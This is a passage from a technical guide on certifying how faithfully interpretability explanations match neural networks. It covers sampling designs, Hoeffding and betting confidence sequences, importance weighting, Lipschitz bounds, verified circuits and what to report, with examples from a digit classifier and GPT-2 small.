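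**The best protection against a misleading emulator is to choose some of the trials without it.** Suppose 100 trials remain in the two-coefficient example, and the researcher draws 30 at random from the whole square. Even if the other 70 are useless, the random trials have a 98% chance of hitting the failing triangle and a 61% chance of finding an error above 0.75. With 70 random trials, the chance of finding an error that large rises to 89%.

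Asiaee builds the reserve into every draw:

q = (1 − α)Π + αq̃

A share α of the interventions comes from the adaptive sampler q̃, and the rest come from the stated intervention distribution Π. Because every intervention in Π can still be selected, the researcher can correct the average for the uneven sampling. A large α requires more trials when the explanation is good. In one test, the median number of trials needed to confirm a fidelity of 0.90 rose from 64 with α = 0 to 121 with α = 0.3 and 255 with α = 0.7.

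For 400 trials on five coefficients, a reasonable split would be 50 spread evenly, 200 drawn at random from the stated distribution and 150 chosen by a rule that fits the purpose. The random trials alone have a 95% chance of catching a failure that covers 1.5% of the distribution. They also give an unbiased estimate of the average, and they can test the emulator if the researcher keeps them out of the fit until that test is done. The researcher should record how each trial was chosen, because the failure rate among deliberately selected trials is not a valid estimate of the rate across the whole range.

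## Putting a confidence bound on the claim

A researcher who keeps a share of random trials can report their average and also a confidence bound, such as "with 95% confidence, the explanation agrees with the network on at least 90% of interventions drawn from this distribution". Asiaee's Certified Interventional Fidelity (July 2026) produces such bounds for any score between 0 and 1. These bounds apply to averages, so a claim about every point in the range needs either a limit on how fast the error can change or a mathematical proof.

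### A fixed number of trials

In the simplest case, the researcher chooses the number of trials n in advance, draws every input and intervention independently from the stated distributions, and averages the scores at the end. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average then has a probability of at least 1 − δ of lying within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true average. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of ±0.05 therefore takes ln(40)/(2 × 0.05²) trials, or 738 after rounding up. A margin of ±0.01 takes 18,445.

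These numbers don't depend on the size of the model, the number of coefficients or the shape of the failing region. The formula allows for the most variable scores possible, half of them 0 and half 1, so its bound is looser than necessary for an explanation that nearly always matches the network.

### Why repeated looks break the interval

Researchers often check the results after 100 trials, check again after 200, and stop when the evidence looks strong enough. Each check is another chance for the interval to be wrong. If an interval misses the true value 5% of the time at any single check, the chance that it misses at least once in ten evenly spaced checks is about 19%, and that chance approaches 100% as the checks continue indefinitely. Someone who stops at a favourable moment is more likely to stop at one of these misses.

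A confidence sequence avoids this by dividing the permitted 5% among all possible looks. Asiaee's simplest version gives the look after trial n the share

δ_n = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ over all n, so the researcher can check the interval after every trial and stop at any point. The first check gets an error probability of about 3% and the hundredth about 0.0003%, so the intervals are wider than Hoeffding's. A margin of ±0.05 takes 4,172 trials instead of 738.

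### Betting against a candidate value

Most of that extra cost comes from ignoring how little the scores vary. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive narrower sequences from an imaginary game. Suppose the researcher wants to rule out a disagreement rate of m = 10%. A bettor starts with $1 and, before each trial, bets that the disagreement Z will be below m. After n trials, the bettor's wealth is

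K_n(m) = (1 + λ₁(Z₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λ_n(Z_n − m))

where λ_t is the size of the bet, negative for a bet on low values. It may depend on earlier results but not on the current one.

If the true rate is 10%, every bet is fair and the expected wealth stays at $1. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 to 1 in 20. Once it reaches $20, the researcher can rule out 10% with 95% confidence, whenever that happens. The researcher plays the same game against every candidate rate, and the confidence sequence consists of the rates against which the wealth has not yet reached $20.

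Asiaee limits the size of each bet to 1/2. At this limit, and with m = 0.10, each agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.05 and each disagreement multiplies it by 0.55, so one disagreement cancels about 12 agreements. It takes 62 agreements in a row to turn $1 into $20. Asiaee's betting rule starts with smaller bets, so even a perfect explanation needs 64 trials to pass the 0.90 threshold. Under the Hoeffding version, it needs 889.

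### Results for the digit classifier

Asiaee applied both versions to the simplified digit networks described earlier, which keep only some of the 512 hidden units. When each retained unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, none of the twelve simplified networks reached a certified fidelity of 0.90. The best had an estimated fidelity of 0.689 with a margin of 0.046, which rules out 0.90 for all twelve. When the chance was 10%, several passed.

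| How the explanation simplifies the network | Units kept | Estimated fidelity | Trials to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Trials to certify 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no simplification | 512 | 1.000 | 889 | 64 |
| drops the least variable units | 256 | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| merges units | 256 | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| drops units at random | 256 | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |
| drops the least variable units | 128 | 0.917 | more than 10,000 | 4,725 |

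Betting reduces the number of trials most when the fidelity is well above the threshold. At 0.917, even the betting version needs thousands of trials, because the fidelity is close to the threshold.

The network in the fourth row lost half of its hidden units at random and also passed, so certifying 0.90 under mild swaps doesn't show that a method chose the right units. Random removal is a useful baseline for any certified score.

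### Results for GPT-2 small

For the indirect-object task, Asiaee patched a set of heads at once and measured the clipped recovery score. Five circuits with 3 to 13 heads had average recoveries between 0.959 and 0.972. After 2,000 trials, the margin was about 0.070 with Hoeffding and 0.005 with betting. The lower bound for the 13-head circuit passed 0.90 after 102 trials with betting and 1,875 with Hoeffding. It passed 0.95 after 357 trials with betting, but no circuit's Hoeffding bound reached 0.95 within 2,000 trials.

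The circuit with only three heads passed 0.90 after 110 trials, so a high certified recovery doesn't establish that a circuit is complete. The large adversarial evaluation described earlier, which used more varied donors and compared whole output distributions, found a poor fit on this task. Both results can be correct because they concern different intervention distributions and scores.

### Checking that the sequences hold

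Asiaee tested the guarantee on one simplified digit network, after estimating its true disagreement rate from 100,000 random trials. The test had 500 runs of up to 2,000 trials each. Asiaee used an aggressive stopping rule, checking the interval every ten trials and ending the run the first time the interval excluded a value chosen in advance. The table gives the share of runs in which the interval contained the true rate when the run stopped.

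| Stated confidence | Hoeffding version | Betting version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 95% | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| 90% | 1.000 | 0.930 |

The lowest coverage, 0.930, is for the 90% sequence, so it exceeds its target. It would fall short only if the stated confidence were 95%. The Hoeffding version always contained the true value, which confirms that it is wider than necessary.

### Comparing explanations and scanning components

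The best way to compare two explanations is to test both on the same inputs and interventions and analyse the difference in each trial. If one explanation fails on 10% of trials and the other fails on those plus another 2%, their scores differ on 2% of trials, so the variance of the paired difference is about a tenth of what it would be with separate samples.

In Asiaee's example under heavy swaps, merging units gave a disagreement rate 0.033 lower than dropping them at random. The Hoeffding margin of 0.067 was too wide to establish a difference, but the betting margin of 0.016 was narrow enough to exclude zero.

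Testing many components makes it more likely that some intervals are wrong. If a researcher computes a separate 95% interval for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, up to seven of the intervals may be wrong on average, and the highest score is especially likely to be an overestimate. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of components. With δ = 0.05/144, Hoeffding's inequality needs 1,732 trials per head for a margin of ±0.05, compared with 738 for a single head. The increase is fairly small because the required number of trials per head grows only logarithmically with the number of components.

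Asiaee also suggests dropping clearly inferior candidates early, or controlling the expected share of false discoveries. Another solution is to choose the best component on one set of trials and bound its score on a new set, so that the bound needs no correction for the search.

### Adaptive trials with the original target

The random share protects against a misleading search, but the adaptive trials can also contribute to the average. As described earlier, Asiaee draws each intervention from a mixture q, in which a share α comes from an adaptive sampler and the rest from the stated distribution Π. The result of intervention i then gets the weight

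w = Π(i) / q(i)

The weight is the intervention's probability under the target distribution divided by its actual probability of selection. The method is called importance weighting.

In the two-coefficient example, suppose the target is uniform over the square, α is 0.3, and the adaptive sampler has found the failing triangle and draws only from it. The triangle then receives 0.7 × 12.5% + 30%, or 38.75%, of the trials. A plain average would put fidelity at 0.61 instead of 0.875. Each trial inside the triangle has a weight of 12.5/38.75, or about 0.32, so the weighted failure rate is 0.3875 × 0.32, or about 12.5%, the same as under the target.

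The mixture always keeps at least 70% of the target probability, so no weight exceeds 1/0.7, or about 1.43. For a given number of trials, the Hoeffding margin grows by this factor. Keeping the same margin multiplies the number of trials by the factor's square, which is about two, so 738 trials become 1,506.

Betting reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. The scores have to be divided by 1.43 to stay between 0 and 1, which turns the 10% threshold into 7%. A clean trial then multiplies the wealth by at most 1.035 instead of 1.05, so a perfect run needs 88 trials instead of 62. This helps explain why adaptive sampling slowed the certification of good explanations in Asiaee's tests. A sampler that finds the failures precisely can still help. In the example above, the variance of the weighted scores is less than a quarter of the variance under purely random draws.

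The method comes from research on learning systems that choose their own data, such as a website deciding which article to show. The closest predecessor is *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas, 2021). *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) extends the approach from averages to the whole distribution of outcomes. This would let us bound the 99th percentile of an explanation's error, which is closer to what a safety claim needs.

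Weighting works only if the researcher fixes and records each selection probability before seeing the result. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) compares weighting with an alternative that needs no such record. The researcher keeps a separate confidence sequence for each stratum, such as a prompt group, and combines them according to each group's share of the target. The researcher can use earlier results in any way to choose which group to sample next, but must keep sampling every group and divide the permitted error among them. With 24 groups and 95% confidence overall, an equal split allows each group an error probability of only about 0.2%.

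### What a clean run leaves open

Suppose a researcher plans 300 independent trials and all of them agree with the explanation. If the true failure rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.99%. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. This is much tighter than Hoeffding's margin for 300 trials, 7.8%, because it uses the exact probability that all the trials agree. If the researcher had been free to stop at any time, the bound from Asiaee's betting sequence would be about 2%.

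A failure rate of 1% means 10,000 failures in a million uses. The bound doesn't limit how bad those failures are unless the score measures the size of each error, not just whether one occurred.

The calculation assumes independent trials. If the 300 trials consist of 25 coefficients on each of 12 prompts, and failure depends only on the prompt, there are only 12 independent observations. If none of the 12 prompts produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 22%.

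A narrow interval also can't correct a mistake in the experiment. One of the methods that Asiaee evaluated, "hard pruning", scored about 0.10 even when it kept 384 of the 512 units. Random guessing among ten digits would score the same, and dropping units at random scored 0.988 at the same size, which suggests an error in the code for hard pruning. The interval around 0.10 is still valid for the network that the code produced. Asiaee writes that, for explanations in general, the method estimates a chosen score reliably but can't establish that the score or the alignment captures the network's causal structure.

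### Space-filling designs need replicates

The points of a space-filling design depend on one another by construction, so the usual formulas don't apply to them. Suppose 300 points lie evenly along the diagonal a + b = 1 of the square in the two-coefficient example. All 300 agree with the explanation, so the formula for a clean run would put the failure rate below 1%, although the true rate is 12.5%.

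*Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration* (Owen, 2026) reviews the standard solution, which is to use independent scrambles. With ten independently scrambled Sobol' batches of 64 points each, the researcher computes a confidence interval from the ten batch averages instead of the 640 individual results.

Owen describes a simulation by L'Ecuyer and colleagues that tested such intervals in 2,400 settings. The standard Student's t interval fell clearly short of its stated 95% coverage in only 3 of them, all with five replicates. The percentile bootstrap, a common resampling method, fell short in 1,689. Ten replicates with Student's t are therefore a reasonable default, although the method has no guarantee for a fixed number of replicates.

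Owen also warns against altering a batch of Sobol' points. They work best when the batch size is a power of two, and a batch of 1,000 can be less accurate than one of 512. Skipping the first few points can also reduce accuracy, so a researcher who discards failed runs may lose the advantage of using Sobol' points.

*Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (Jain, Hickernell and colleagues, 2025) obtains a guarantee by betting on the batch averages. Its results favour many small batches. Larger batches make each average more accurate but leave fewer averages, and part of the interval's width depends only on the number of averages. For a function of one input that jumps between 0 and 1, with a budget of 1,024 runs, the best choice is 128 batches of 8 points. If the variance were known, the full interval would be 0.048 wide, compared with 0.082 for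 independent draws.

A simpler option is to use the space-filling design to look for failures and fit the emulator, then draw a separate random test set for the bound.

### Bounding the error at every point

None of these intervals limits the largest error in the range. For that, the researcher needs a slope limit, which mathematicians call a Lipschitz bound. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, give the usual definition. A function f has the bound L if, for all inputs x and x′,

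‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

If every point of the range lies within the fill distance h of a tested point, then the error anywhere is at most

largest tested error + L × h

In the two-coefficient example, the error inside the failing triangle is 3(a + b − 1.5). It rises by 3 per unit of a and by 3 per unit of b, so its steepest slope is √(3² + 3²), or 3√2. The three-by-three grid of cell centres has a fill distance of √2/6 and a largest tested error of 0.5. The bound is therefore

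0.5 + 3√2 × √2/6 = 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5

This bound equals the true maximum error, which is at (1, 1), because the error rises at its steepest rate all the way from the nearest tested point to that corner. Elsewhere the bound is loose. Near (1/6, 1/6), it allows an error of 1.0, although the true error is zero.

The slope limit has to come from knowledge of the function, because the trials can only show that the slope is at least a certain size. The steepest slope observed between the nine grid points is 1.5, from an error of 0 at (5/6, 1/2) to 0.5 at (5/6, 5/6). Using 1.5 as the limit would give an error bound of 0.85, but the error exceeds that somewhere. The error must also be continuous, such as a difference in logits, because a score that jumps between agreement and disagreement has no slope limit.

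Even when a limit on the slope is known, using it takes many trials if there are many coefficients. Suppose the slope is at most 3√2 and every tested error is zero. With two coefficients, showing that the error never exceeds 0.75 takes a four-by-four grid, or 16 trials for each prompt. With ten, it takes nine levels per coefficient, or about 3.5 billion trials for each prompt.

### Why large networks rarely have useful slope limits

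Newhouse and colleagues describe two obstacles. Standard attention has no slope limit over all possible inputs, and computing a network's exact limit is intractable in general. Researchers therefore usually combine limits for the separate parts, multiplying them from layer to layer. If each of 24 layers can at most double a difference, the combined limit is nearly 17 million, even if no real input comes close to it.

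Researchers trained transformers with modified attention and constrained weights so that there was always a limit on how sharply the output could change with the input. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit below 10 predicted the next token correctly 21% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. Loosening the constraints enough to match the ordinary model raised the limit to 10²⁶⁴, which is too high for any feasible design to give a useful bound. However, the loosened model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, so it probably behaved far more smoothly than the limit allows.

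The survey *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still lists the trade-off between tight limits and the computation needed to find them, and the extension of guarantees to large transformers, as open challenges. An intervention study needs a limit only for the chosen coefficients, within their permitted ranges and on the chosen prompts. This local limit can be much smaller than one over all inputs, but the researcher still has to prove it.

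Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, shows how the limits enter a layer-by-layer argument. Suppose a substitute for each block of a transformer differs from the original by at most ε_i, and both versions of block i have the slope limit L_i. Then the outputs of the complete models differ by at most

Σ_i ε_i × (product of L_j over all later blocks j)

With twelve blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the total error is at most 0.12 if every slope limit is 1, but 40.95 if every limit is 2. Andric checked the theorem in the proof language Lean. But nobody can currently prove useful limits for all blocks of a real transformer, and Andric measured the errors ε_i only on recorded prompts, so the certificates cover only those prompts. The substitutes were copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so the experiments test the certification procedure more than they test any explanation.

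### What proofs have achieved

Proofs about explanations exist for small networks. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies on models from 151 random seeds. More faithful explanations of the mechanism led to tighter bounds, so a proof can also test how well the mechanism is understood. The main obstacle was that small errors with no recognisable structure accumulated through the calculation.

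In their work on verified vision circuits, Hadad and colleagues measured how often circuits stayed within the tolerance throughout a small continuous region around the chosen images. Circuits selected by sampling did so in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. Circuits selected by proof did so in every case and were only slightly larger, but each took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for sampling.

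They also proved guarantees that hold when the components outside the circuit take any combination of activations that some input in the region would produce. Circuits found by setting those components to zero or to their averages met the tolerance in 33% to 63% of cases in this test, again compared with 100% for the proved circuits. Ideally, patching studies would provide this kind of guarantee, but current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models.

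In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) apply verification to single layers of language models. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, similar networks that imitate an MLP's output. Researchers often attribute features found in these stand-ins to the model. For each test sentence, Ladner and Althoff collected the activations of reworded versions and formed the smallest convex region containing them. They then used a verifier to bound the largest gap between GPT-2 and its stand-in anywhere in that region.

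For the autoencoder in layer 1, the proved gap was typically below 1 in every coordinate, which is about as much as rewording a sentence changes GPT-2's own activations. The proved gap grew in later layers, but so did the largest gaps found by direct search, so the increase isn't just an artefact of a loose proof. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to be easier to verify reduced its bound by about 90%.

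These guarantees each cover one layer. Combining them into a guarantee for the whole model requires each layer's region to contain everything the previous layer can produce from its own region. At layer 6, the region was about five times too small. For an intervention on a full language model, a researcher can currently offer a bound on an average, along with the worst error found by a deliberate search.

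### What to report

A reader needs the following details to interpret the result or repeat the experiment:

- Target: the claim, the score, the tolerance, and the distributions of prompts and interventions over which the score is an average.
- Range: the limits on each coefficient, any joint limit, and the prompts used to set them.
- Design: how many trials were random, space-filling or adaptive, and which of them shared a prompt.
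- Seeds: the random seeds for the draws, the scrambles and any sampled text.
- Exclusions: every discarded trial and the reason, with the score recalculated as if all of them had failed. Discarding 30 of 738 trials can hide a failure rate of 4%.
- Adaptive share: the value of α, the rule behind the adaptive sampler, and whether the average uses the weights.
- Interval: the method, the confidence level, whether the number of trials was fixed in advance, and any correction for multiple comparisons.
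- Worst case found: the largest confirmed error, the prompt and intervention that produced it, and how many trials went into the search.
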